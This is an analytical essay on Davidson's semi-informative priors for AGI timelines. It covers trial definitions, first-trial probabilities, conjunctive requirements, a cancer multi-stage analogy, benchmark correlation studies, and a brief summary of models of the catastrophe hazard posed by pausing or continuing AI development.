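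Davidson finds such large shifts implausible, and takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100. He acknowledges that he sometimes adjusts inputs after seeing the results they produce. But here the adjustment relies on the 64 failures, and the first-trial probability is supposed to reflect a judgement made before any of them.

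Davidson's final forecast starts with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, 30% on rules that count each calendar year as a trial, and 60% on rules that count research effort or computing power instead.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
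| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The central calendar-year rule by itself gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 and 18% by 2100. Adding the other rules therefore nearly doubles the 2036 forecast but makes little difference to the 2100 one. Epoch AI notes that the chance of AGI doesn't reach 50% until after 2100.

A single figure such as 8% doesn't show how much the rules behind it disagree. In the mix of three first-trial probabilities above, the average of 5.4% combines forecasts as different as 18% and 1.5%. The average is enough for someone who wants the best expected outcome, but someone who mainly wants to avoid being badly unprepared may care more about the 18% forecast, even if the rule that produced it has little weight left.

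### Is AI research a series of equal trials?

Davidson published his forecast together with reviews by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Hanson's review, *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions clearly at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout. The most controversial assumption in Davidson's model is that every trial has the same chance of success. He discusses it in his report and at greater length in his reply to Hájek and Strasser.

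A reader who commented on Epoch AI's explainer called the model "useless". The reader accepted a sequence of trials as a reasonable simplification, but rejected the assumption that their chance of success is constant. The reader saw no clear-cut "first trial" in AI research, and no reason why its chance of success should be related to that of all later trials.

The history of technology partly supports the critics. Early attempts at an invention often have no chance of success because a necessary material or component doesn't exist yet. Once the last missing piece arrives, success can follow quickly. In such cases, the yearly chance of success stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply, and an observer can learn little from the early failures about when the rise will begin.

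Davidson gives three replies. The simplest is to start counting later. If AGI was out of reach for the first ten years, moving the start date to 1966 raises the central forecast only from 4.2% to 4.3%. He admits that the real chance wouldn't have jumped from zero in that year. He also tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. In these, the yearly chance starts near zero, but after 20 to 50 years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's.

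His third reply, in Appendix 12 of the report, is that the forecast doesn't need trials. Suppose hidden prerequisites have already fixed the year of AGI's arrival, but nobody knows that year. A forecaster could spread their belief over the possible years in the proportions given by P(n). After ruling out the years up to 2020, they would also get 4.2% for 2036. The trials are then just a convenient way to describe the forecaster's uncertainty, and the critics' steep rise is compatible with the forecast as long as nobody knows when the rise will come.

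Davidson argues in Appendix 12 that the shape of P(n) matters much less than the inputs. He expects that switching to another distribution would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two, as long as forecasters keep the same view of how hard AGI is and how much they should learn from failure.

Davidson compares his distribution with two that decline more slowly. The first is the geometric distribution of a known constant hazard, which gives a 5.2% chance of AGI by 2036 for a first-trial probability of 1/300, and 15% for 1/100. The second is flat, with the same unconditional chance of AGI in every year from 1956 to 2036, and the corresponding figures are 5.3% and 16%. He concludes that a slower decline would make no significant difference.

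The figures for the flat distribution are wrong, however, because they leave out the failures up to 2020. With a flat 1/100 a year, 64% of the total probability falls in the first 64 years. Once those years have passed without AGI, only 36% is left, so the chance for the next 16 years is 16/36, or 44%. With 1/300 a year, it is 16/236, or 6.8%. The claim that the shape matters little therefore holds at his central value, where switching to the flat distribution raises the forecast from 4.2% to 6.8%, but not at the top of his range, where it raises the forecast from 8.9% to 44%.

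Davidson could reply that nobody should use a flat distribution without an end date in mind, and he says as much elsewhere in the report. If the flat 1/100 continued, it would make AGI certain by 2056. But some people do expect AGI by a certain date, and for them the choice of distribution matters a great deal. He also describes his argument as inconclusive and lists eleven other distributions that he hasn't tested. (One of them, the Lomax distribution, is the continuous version of his own.)

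Appendix 12 is a good answer to the objection that research isn't a series of equal trials. But if the result depends mainly on the inputs, the forecast is only as reliable as the first-trial probability, which Davidson bases on four reference classes he considers weak evidence.

### Six more years

If 2026 ends without AGI, the six more failed years will have lowered the yearly chance in the central calendar-year case only from 1/364 to 1/370. The chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 will be 10/379, or 2.6%. That is lower than the original 4.2% almost entirely because ten years remain instead of sixteen. First-trial probabilities of 1/1000 and 1/100 give ten-year chances of 0.9% and 5.6%, respectively.

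These six years are a poor test of the model. At the end of 2020, the central case implied a 1.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, and a first-trial probability of 1/100 implied 3.6%. Almost any version made six more failures likely, so they can't show which version is right.

Like Laplace's rule, the model ignores the progress of AI systems since 2020, so anyone who applies it now has to decide how far that progress should raise the forecast. Davidson warned in 2021 that ignoring what AI systems could do mattered, but he thought it made the model's near-term forecasts too high, because the systems of the time were nowhere near able to run a company, write a novel or conduct scientific research. For readers who felt sure that AGI would not arrive by 2025, he recalculated his combined forecast as if those years had already passed, and the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%.

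A chance of 2.6% corresponds to odds of 10 to 369. To raise it to 50%, Bayes' rule requires the progress of 2021 to 2026 to be about 37 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as it would be otherwise. For a forecaster who started at 1/100, a factor of 17 would be enough. People will disagree about whether the evidence is that strong, but the model gives them a specific probability to start from.

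They may also disagree about the number of failures. In September 2026 some people claimed that AGI had arrived, and others disputed it. The first group has nothing left to forecast, while the second will count 2026 as the seventieth failure if nothing changes by December. The model requires a yes or no for every year, but the commenter on Epoch AI's explainer had quibbled in passing that AGI might be a matter of degree.

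## Counting computing power and research effort instead of years

Davidson's calendar-year rule gives AGI the same chance of arriving in a year with a hundred AI researchers as in a year with a hundred thousand. His other two rules tie the chance to research effort and computing power. Under these rules, each unit of input has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, whether the unit takes a decade or a week.

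If every trial succeeds with probability p and a year contains m trials, the hazard for that year is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. Suppose a trial is a tenfold increase in the computation used in the largest training run (the process of fitting an AI model to data), and each trial has a known 4% chance of producing AGI. If that computation doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, and the yearly hazard is 2.4%. If a tenfold increase takes eight years, the yearly hazard is 0.5%. In a year when nobody sets a new record, the hazard is zero. Slower growth in computation would therefore lower the yearly chance of AGI even if AGI had become no harder to build.

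### Deriving the rule for research effort

For research, one trial is a 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years so far, where a researcher-year is one person's work for a year. Davidson derives this from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress:

dA/dt = δ L A^φ.

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of AI researchers and δ is a positive constant. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make researchers more productive and negative if they make good ideas harder to find.

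Davidson needs φ to be below 1. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ L A^(φ−1). With φ = 1, this growth rate would rise in proportion to the number of researchers. In the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially, but technology kept improving at a roughly steady rate, so φ must be lower.

Now divide the original equation by A^φ and add up over time. With R for the total researcher-years so far, this gives

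A^(1−φ) = (1 − φ) δ R, and hence A = k Rᵐ, with m = 1/(1 − φ),

where k is another constant. If φ is 0.5, then m is 2, and a 1% rise in R raises A by 2.01%. The increase is 2.01% whether the field has accumulated a thousand researcher-years or a million. Davidson then assumes that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. It follows that each 1% rise in R does too.

The evidence on φ supports only the step from R to A. Giving equal percentage rises in technology equal chances of success is a judgement. Davidson defends it by saying that each 1% rise seems to involve a similar amount of qualitative progress.

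### Why percentages?

Suppose instead that every researcher-year is one trial, and the number of researchers grows by 11% a year. The latest year then accounts for about a tenth of all AI research ever done. With one virtual success, the forecaster's chance of AGI arriving in the next year settles at 1 − 1/1.11, or about 10%, and would stay there even after a thousand years of failure.

Counting this way also implies far more knowledge than anyone had in 1956, before research began. With one virtual success, 80% of the probability lies between a ninth of the median number of trials and nine times the median. A field growing by 11% a year covers that range in about 42 years, so the forecaster would be claiming to know roughly which four decades would produce AGI.

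If each trial is a 1% increase in computing power or research effort, steady exponential growth produces a constant number of trials per year, about 10.5 at 11% growth. The yearly chance of transformative AI then falls slowly with each year that passes without success, as it does in the calendar-year model.

Treating each 1% increase in cumulative research as a trial leaves a large chance that AGI arrives extremely late. Davidson considers a case where the number of researchers grows by 12.9% a year until about 2100 and then stays constant. Each 1% increase then takes longer than the last, so trials become rare. The chance that AGI takes more than 300 years of effort is 35%, and the chance that it takes more than 1.2 million years is still 28%, compared with about 0.02% when each calendar year is a trial. Counting percentages therefore comes close to giving a one-in-four chance that AGI never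 arrives, without any argument that it is impossible.

### From 4% to 8%

Davidson derives the first-trial probability for research from the calendar-year rule. He reasons that 1/300 a year would suit a field growing at a typical rate, which he takes to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses a growth rate of 11% a year, based mainly on the growth in peer-reviewed papers. A calendar year of AI research then counts as ln(1.11)/ln(1.043), or about 2.5, typical years.

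The 64 failed years become 159 failures, and the 16 years to the end of 2036 become 40 new trials. With the 299 virtual failures of the central case, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%,

compared with 4% for calendar years. Two and a half times as many trials less than double the forecast because the same growth rate also adds failures to the past. If a calendar year counts as c typical years, the forecast is 16c/(299 + 80c), which can never exceed 20%, however fast the field grows.

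The data behind the 11% are poor. Davidson found estimates from 3% to 21%, which would put the forecast between 3% and 11%. With 8.6% as the typical growth rate, the forecast is 5%. He also warns against counting growth twice. Anyone who chose 1/300 because they expected AI research to expand quickly shouldn't raise the forecast again when it does. None of his rules treats the expansion itself as evidence, though people may join a field because it is making progress.

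### From research to computing power

For computing power, one trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation yet used to develop an AI system. The derivation is the same, with the growth of this record in place of the number of researchers. Davidson would have preferred to count all the computation used in AI research, but that is harder to measure.

He starts the count with the computation that $1 could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by a factor of 10¹¹, and the largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. That run therefore used about 17.7 orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) more computation than $1 bought in 1956. He assumes that the price falls another hundredfold by 2036, and that the largest run then costs $100 million in his cautious case and $100 billion in his aggressive case. (The heading of his table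 for the aggressive case says "$100 million" by mistake.) Together, the lower price and higher spending add 3.3 orders of magnitude in the cautious case and 6.3 in the aggressive case.

To set the first-trial probability, he compares computation with research. Better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given performance on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. AI research roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to five doublings of computation. If one doubling of research were worth only one of computation, the cautious forecast would rise from 7% to 13%.

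Three other methods use rough estimates of the computation in biological brains. The lifetime anchor gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses 10²⁴ operations, about as many as a human brain performs in thirty years. The evolution anchor gives it a 50% chance by 10⁴¹, an estimate of the operations performed by all nervous systems during animal evolution. This anchor starts counting at 10²¹, the computation needed to run a human-sized brain for two weeks, on the view that developers would have to run an AGI for at least that long to fix its faults. The log-uniform model covers the same range as the evolution anchor but spreads the probability evenly over it.

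| Method | Counting starts at | AGI by 2036, cautious spending | AGI by 2036, aggressive spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with research | $1 of computation in 1956 | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | $1 of computation in 1956 | 9% | 16% |
| Evolution anchor | 10²¹ operations | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 10²¹ operations | 15% | 29% |

The average over all four methods and both spending cases is 15%. Changing the unit from years to computation explains only part of the rise from 4%. The comparison with research, which keeps the 1956 start date, gives about 10% when the two spending cases are weighted equally.

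The rule for computing power would also count no trial if researchers found a much better algorithm but trained it with less computation than the current record. Davidson suggests that future work could define a trial by labour and computation together.

### Why a late start date matters more here

Starting in 2000 made little difference to the central calendar-year forecast, because it removed only 44 failures. The other two rules count many more trials before 2020, so a later start could raise their forecasts more.

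Davidson's high estimate for research combines a calendar-year probability of 1/100 with 16% growth. Each year then counts as about 3.5 typical years. Starting in 1956 gives 226 failures and 56 new trials, so the forecast is 56/(99 + 226 + 56), or 15%. Starting in 2000 gives only 71 failures, which raises the forecast to 25%. The same change raises his central estimate from 8% to 10%.

The evolution anchor shows the same effect for computing power. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations, so only 2.5 orders of magnitude counted as failures by 2020. In the cautious case the chance is 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%. If all 17.7 orders of magnitude since 1956 counted as failures, the chance would be 8%. This explains why the evolution anchor gives a higher forecast than the lifetime anchor, even though it assumes that AGI needs far more computation.

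A late start is easier to defend for computing power than for research. If AGI needs about as much computation as a brain, the failure of much smaller machines is little evidence of how hard AGI is to build. But Davidson calls the biological hypotheses highly speculative, and half the weight in his 15% estimate is on methods that use those hypotheses to discard nearly all the failures.

### End points and rising hazards

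Some forecasters believe that AGI will almost certainly arrive by a particular date or level of computation. The log-uniform model is one way to express this belief. Davidson assigns a 20% probability to AGI needing more than 10⁴¹ operations and spreads the other 80% evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹, which gives 4% to each.

Those are unconditional chances. To get the hazard, divide each 4% by the probability that is left:

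| Order of magnitude above 10²¹ | Probability left at its start | Chance of AGI during it, if AGI has not arrived earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 4.0% |
| 5th | 84% | 4.8% |
| 10th | 64% | 6.3% |
| 15th | 44% | 9.1% |
| 20th | 24% | 16.7% |

The hazard quadruples even though every order of magnitude is equally likely in advance. If the forecaster held no probability in reserve, each order of magnitude would have 5%, and the hazard for the last one would be 100%. The hazard also reaches 100% in any other forecast that gives AGI a 100% chance of arriving by some end point, whatever the forecast's shape. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive by 10⁴¹ operations, and sees just before then that it hasn't, must be sure that it will arrive in the last step.

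If the forecaster keeps 20% in reserve, the hazard no longer has to rise. A constant hazard of 7.7% per order of magnitude would also give a total probability of 80%, but it would put more of that probability near the start, where the forecaster may have no reason to put it.

The beta prior cannot produce a rising hazard, because every failure lowers its estimate of the chance of success on the next trial. It can match a high probability of AGI by some end point only by making early success very likely, as it did for the forecaster who was 90% sure of AGI within a hundred years. Greater confidence about the far end of the range also makes AGI much more likely at the near end, which is absurd. If each order of magnitude is one trial, being 90% sure of AGI within twenty of them requires a 31% chance on the first, and being 95% sure requires 49%.

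### How far have training runs grown since GPT-3?

Forecasts based on computing power are accurate only if their assumptions about computing are. In Davidson's cautious case, the largest run by 2036 uses about 2,200 times the computation of GPT-3, or 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. He considered this conservative because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. At that pace, the cost of the largest run would have passed $100 million within three years of GPT-3, rather than the sixteen years in his cautious case.

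The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites 2022 research reporting that the computation used to train machine-learning models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If the largest runs kept to that pace after September 2020, they passed the cautious case's level for 2036 in the spring of 2026 and reached about 4,000 times the computation of GPT-3 by September 2026. Because this is an extrapolation, the table below also gives results for less growth. It shows the probability each method assigned in 2020 to AGI arriving by the time the record for training computation had grown by each amount.

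| Growth since GPT-3 | Comparison with research | Lifetime anchor | Evolution anchor | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| 100 times | 4% | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 6% | 8% | 12% | 13% |
| 4,000 times | 7% | 9% | 14% | 16% |

If the field grew by 11% a year, the researcher-year rule gives about a 3% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2026, roughly twice the calendar-year figure. As with calendar years, the absence of transformative AI since 2020 is weak evidence against any of these methods, but the growth in training runs could be strong evidence against the cautious spending forecast.

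That forecast also leaves no trials for the next ten years if training runs have already reached the level it predicted for 2036. In the aggressive case, starting from 4,000 times GPT-3's compute, the record would still grow by 2.7 orders of magnitude by 2036. The chance of AGI by then would be 5% under the comparison with research and 14% under the log-uniform model.

The gap between those two forecasts widens as failures accumulate. In 2020, the next tenfold increase had a 2.2% chance of producing AGI in the forecast without an end point and a 4.4% chance in the forecast with one. After growth of 4,000 times without AGI, the first chance falls to 2.0%, because the failures suggest that AGI is harder than expected, and the second rises to 5.3%, because they suggest that it is closer.

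### What happens to the hazard during a pause?

Suppose AI companies stopped training larger models for a year. Under the computing-power rule, AGI could not arrive in that year, and the year would not count as a failure. Under the calendar-year rule, taken literally, AGI would have its usual chance of arriving that year. Recent work on slowing AI development makes a similar distinction about an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

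In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan divides the hazard of this catastrophe in two, using terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with every gain in capability. With F for capability, the total hazard is

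λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability and S is the stock of knowledge from safety research. A pause sets dF/dt to zero, which removes the step hazard but leaves the state hazard.

Suppose a one-year pause is added to a five-year development programme with a total hazard of 2% a year. This example ignores safety research for now and assumes that the danger ends with the programme.

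| Source of the 2% | Chance of catastrophe in the pause year | Total without the pause | Total with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All state hazard | 2% | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Half state, half step | 1% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| All step hazard | 0% | 9.6% | 9.6% |

The pause never lowers the total risk in this example. At best it postpones the danger, and if the hazard depends on time, it adds another year of exposure. A pause is worthwhile only if it makes later development safer, and in Gan's model only safety research can do that.

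Gan illustrates this with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything in 18 months. The probability of catastrophe over those months is 75%, though Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of only 5% to 10% for such outcomes. He assumes that half the hazard is state hazard. A twelve-month pause at the start then adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the first models are not very dangerous. Safety research during the pause cuts the cumulative hazard afterwards from 1.39 to 0.49. The total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40% probability of catastrophe. However, that improvement is an assumption, since Gan set the productivity of safety research to reproduce the AI Futures Project's own figure of 40%.

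The timing of a pause matters too. Just before the end of the 18 months, the hazard in this scenario is 1.20 a month, and half of that is state hazard. Pausing then would halve the monthly hazard, but a month of waiting would still carry a 44% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 0.2% at the start.

Safety research can't always make a delay worthwhile. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a case with no step hazard and a state hazard equally high at every level of capability. If safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, the speed of development doesn't change the hazard on any date, so slower development only adds months of danger at the end.

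This result depends on both papers' assumption that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top human experts, for example because such an AI, if still under control, can help make its successors safe. If the most capable models remain dangerous for years, a month's pause means a month with a weaker model instead of a stronger one, and doesn't lengthen the period of danger.

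## AGI as several achievements, all of them required

Davidson's basic rule gives AGI its highest yearly chance in the first year of research. That makes little sense if AGI depends on several separate achievements. Suppose it needs four, and researchers have a 10% chance a year of making each one. The chance that they make all four in the first year is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. By the tenth year they have probably made some already, and if they haven't yet made all four, the chance that they finish that year is 4.6%. If the achievements can only come one after another, at most one a year, AGI is impossible in the first three years.

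Davidson thinks AGI may well require several achievements, since many definitions of it are lists of requirements. One list might be driving, teaching, consulting and all the other work that AI would have to automate. Another might be human-level vision, language, planning and social skills. The requirements could also be research breakthroughs that nobody has identified yet. He calls them conjuncts and assumes they are independent, so meeting one doesn't change the probability of meeting any other.

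### Side by side or one after another

In Davidson's conjunctive model, researchers start work on every requirement in 1956 and pursue them all side by side. Each requirement has a beta prior of the kind he uses for AGI as a whole. With one virtual success and β virtual failures, the chance of meeting a given requirement within n years is n/(β + n). For k independent requirements with the same β, the chance of AGI within n years is therefore

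(n/(β + n))ᵏ.

To compare models with different numbers of requirements, Davidson gives them all the same chance of AGI in the first 100 years. His central rule, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, puts that chance at 25%. Two requirements produce the same 25% if each has a first-trial probability of about 1/100, and ten do if each has about 1/17. With a hundred requirements, each one has to be easy, with a first-trial probability of about 42%. The formula then gives these yearly chances of AGI, if it has not arrived earlier:

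| Year of research | One requirement | Two requirements | A hundred requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.01% | under 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.32% | 0.15% | under 0.001% |
| 25 | 0.31% | 0.26% | 0.09% |
| 50 | 0.29% | 0.33% | 0.37% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.46% |
| 200 | 0.20% | 0.27% | 0.34% |

With several requirements, the hazard starts near zero, climbs for decades and then slowly falls. Davidson finds this more intuitive than a steady decline, since AGI surely had a better chance of arriving in 1970 than in 1957. The hazard later falls because, as in the single-requirement model, each year of failure makes the unmet requirements look harder.

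In Davidson's sequential model, researchers must complete the steps in order, at most one per trial. He found no simple formula for this model, so he ran simulations. The hazard stays low for longer and then rises further. With ten steps, it takes about 50 years to overtake the hazard of the single-requirement model. Enough steps would keep the hazard near zero up to the present, but Davidson wouldn't endorse such a model, because he thinks it would have been unreasonable in 1956 to rule out AGI by 2020.

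### The early rise, and a comparison with cancer

The early rise is easiest to derive when each of n steps has the same known rate, u per year. The chance of completing a given step by time t is 1 − exp(−ut), which is close to ut while ut is small. If researchers pursue the steps side by side, the chance that all n are complete is about (ut)ⁿ. At this stage AGI has almost certainly not arrived, so the hazard is roughly the speed at which that chance grows:

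hazard ≈ n uⁿ tⁿ⁻¹.

If the steps must happen in one particular order, only one of the n! possible orders counts. The chance of completion drops to (ut)ⁿ/n!, and

hazard ≈ uⁿ tⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!.

Either way, the hazard grows as time to the power n − 1. Doubling the time multiplies the hazard by 4 with three steps and by 64 with seven.

The hazard grows more slowly once some steps are likely to be complete. Three ordered steps, each with a rate of 5% a year, give a hazard of 0.006% after one year, 0.38% after ten and 2.4% after fifty. The hazard then rises slowly towards 5%, its value when only one step is left, and never falls. The eventual decline in Davidson's models therefore comes entirely from uncertainty about how hard the requirements are.

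Cancer researchers have used the ordered version since the 1950s. Armitage and Doll (1954), in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, examined death rates from 17 types of cancer in England and Wales. The death rate from cancers of the stomach, pancreas and several other digestive organs rose roughly as the sixth power of age between 25 and 74. Seven successive changes in a cell would produce that curve if each had a small, constant chance per year. *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution* gives the same formula, with the number of susceptible cells as an extra factor.

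Some cancers, including those of the lung and breast, did not follow the sixth-power law. Armitage and Doll suggested that the rate of at least one change had varied, for example because smoking had become more common. They calculated that a brief rise in the rate of the first change has most effect early in life, because the altered cells then have decades to go through the other changes. For the last change, only the current rate matters. If AGI requires ordered steps, the same mathematics implies that extra research on the final step would raise the hazard immediately, while extra research on the first might take decades to have much effect.

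However, we can infer little about the number of steps from a rising curve. Armitage and Doll pointed out that fewer than seven stages would fit if some of the rates increased with age. They added that deaths from strokes and gastric ulcers rise with age in a similar way, though hardly by the same mechanism. The power law also holds for only part of life. According to *Profound synchrony of age-specific incidence rates and tumor suppression*, cancer incidence peaks at around 80 and then falls.

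*The multistep pathogenic hypothesis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Foffani, Urso and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model also applies to ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. An exponential curve fitted the incidence of ALS better than a power law did, which counts against a fixed number of ordered steps. The two curves look very similar, and in the paper's simulation a power law accounted for 98.9% of the variation in exactly exponential data. Telling them apart for ALS took thousands of cases, and AGI will have only one arrival date.

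### Why more requirements can raise the forecast

When Davidson applied the conjunctive model to AGI by 2036, adding requirements raised the probability. In each column, all three models have the same 100-year total as a single-requirement rule with the first-trial probability shown:

| Number of requirements | Same total as the 1/1000 rule | Same total as the 1/300 rule | Same total as the 1/50 rule |
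|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5% | 4.2% | 12% |
| Two | 2.1% | 5.4% | 14% |
| A hundred | 2.9% | 6.9% | 15% |

The increase comes from holding the 100-year total fixed. In the 1/300 column, every model gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2056, as judged from 1956. With one requirement, 17.6 percentage points of that fall before the end of 2020 and 3.5 between 2021 and 2036. With a hundred requirements, the figures are 11.6 and 6.2. The years up to 2020 passed without AGI, so a model that assigned them less probability has more left for later years.

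The forecast also depends on which total probability is held fixed. With a hundred requirements and the same 50-year total as the 1/300 rule, the forecast for 2036 is 9.9%. Davidson describes the increase as smaller when the 50-year total is fixed, but his formula makes it larger. With the same 500-year total, the forecast is 2.9%, which is lower than for a single requirement. If the single-requirement rule starts from 1/1000 instead, moving to a hundred requirements with the same 500-year total lowers the forecast from 1.5% to 0.1%. That version gives AGI less than a 0.5% chance in the first century of research. Davidson thinks it unreasonable to be confident in such a view but reasonable to give it some weight.

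He fixes the 100-year total because he already allowed for multiple requirements when he chose 1/300. The historical technologies he based that figure on probably needed several achievements too. Forecasters who haven't allowed for multiple requirements should lower the total first, and could easily end up below 4.2%.

After about 35 years of research, or about 50 in the sequential version, these models give yearly chances within a factor of two of the single-requirement model's. The chances are this close because the forecaster knows that at least one requirement is unmet, but not how many.

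In the hundred-requirement version of the central case, the formula implies that an average of 2.4 requirements were still unmet at the end of 2020, with a 29% chance that only one was. The case where only one remained accounts for about four-fifths of the 6.9% forecast for 2036, so anyone who knew that several remained would have to remove most of that probability.

### When the number left is known

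In an appendix, Davidson gives each remaining requirement a first-trial probability of one half and assumes that researchers have tried and failed to meet it for 64 years. The chance of meeting a given requirement by 2036 is then 16/81, as under Laplace's rule, and the chance of meeting all r requirements is (16/81)ʳ if they are independent. Perfectly correlated requirements of equal difficulty are all met at the same time, so the chance of meeting all of them is the same as the chance of meeting one.

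| Requirements left | AGI by 2036, independent | AGI by 2120, independent | AGI by 2036, perfectly correlated | AGI by 2120, perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% | 20% | 61% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% | 20% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 13.5% | 20% | 61% |

If the requirements are independent, going from one to four cuts the 2036 forecast by a factor of 130 but the 2120 forecast by a factor of only 4.5. The 2036 forecast falls more because each requirement has only about a 20% chance of being met in sixteen years, but is more likely than not to be met within a century.

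The forecast depends heavily on how strongly the requirements' arrival dates are correlated. In a model based on the normal distribution with four requirements, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 3% if the correlation is 0.5 and about 8% if it is 0.8. If some requirements are harder than others and the correlation is perfect, the chance of AGI by a given date equals the chance of meeting the hardest requirement by then.

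The failures can be evidence of correlation. Suppose AGI has always had exactly four requirements, and researchers have met none of them. Under independence, with a first-trial probability of one half, the chance of 64 years without any success is 1/65⁴, or about 1 in 18 million. Under perfect correlation it is 1 in 65. A forecaster who began undecided between the two should now be almost sure that the requirements are correlated. This argument doesn't work if there were many requirements at the start and researchers have met most of them, because a few would remain unmet even under independence.

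The table also assumes that work on every requirement began in 1956. Davidson mentions, but doesn't model, the possibility that researchers have been attempting the remaining ones for only about five years. Five years of failure is weak evidence that a requirement is hard. With the same first-trial probability, three independent requirements, each attempted for only five years, would give a 38% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 0.8% in the table.

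### 997 solved out of 1,000

To show how strong the independence assumption is, Davidson imagines that AGI has 1,000 requirements and researchers have met 997 of them. His model gives a 0.8% chance of meeting the last three by 2036, the same as if there had been only three. Because the requirements are independent, the 997 successes aren't evidence that the other three will be easy. The only relevant evidence is that researchers have failed to meet each of the three for more than sixty years.

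Most people would find this record encouraging. A forecaster who assumed that all 1,000 requirements were equally hard would infer a rate of about 9% a year for each. Each of the last three would then have a 77% chance of being met by 2036, and the chance of meeting all three by then would be 45%.

That is too optimistic, since requirements differ in difficulty and the ones still unmet after 64 years are probably among the hardest. But Davidson's prior allows for those differences, and it still implies that about 15 of the 1,000 should be unmet by now. Under that prior, the chance that three or fewer would be unmet is about 1 in 7,000. A forecaster who could learn from the successes would conclude that requirements of this kind are easier than the prior implied, and would raise the 0.8%.

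Davidson calls independence fairly unrealistic, but adds that a conjunctive model needs only approximate independence between two of the requirements to be better than a single-requirement model. For example, AI systems could acquire hundreds of abilities together and still lack one that depends on something else.

### Have AI abilities arrived together?

Researchers can test part of this by checking whether AI models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, also do well on others. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme hypotheses. In one, every benchmark measures a separate, uncorrelated ability. In the other, a single general ability explains everything the results have in common. Recent data are much closer to the single ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in scores across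 156 language models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one factor explained 79% among frontier models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found average correlations between benchmarks of 0.56 and 0.73.

This is good evidence against treating vision, mathematics, coding and general knowledge as independent requirements. It is weaker evidence about when AI will meet them, because the studies compare models with each other, not the dates when AI reached human level in each ability. Height and vocabulary are also strongly correlated among children of different ages, but a child doesn't necessarily reach adult height and an adult vocabulary in the same year. A single general ability could improve steadily and still take decades longer to reach the level needed for the hardest requirement. In that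 case, it would be wrong to multiply the probabilities, and also wrong to assume that the last requirement is as close as the others.

Some abilities also look partly separate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 90% of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks, but it also finds almost no correlation (0.04) between tests of code generation and difficult general knowledge. The study accepted correlations based on as few as five models, however. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability score, which predicts most benchmark results well. It also cites an analysis by Burnham that found a second pattern, in which models are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

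The choice of benchmarks may matter more than any of these correlations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* warns that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, so a high correlation between them may show only that their designers had similar ideas about what to measure. An ability that no benchmark covers can't lower the correlation, even if AI is far behind on it.

The most likely candidate is long, messy work in the real world. Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported in July 2026 that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks. The best attempts to measure the problem were odd experiments, such as a real cafe and a real shop where AI managers had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He lists the difference between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

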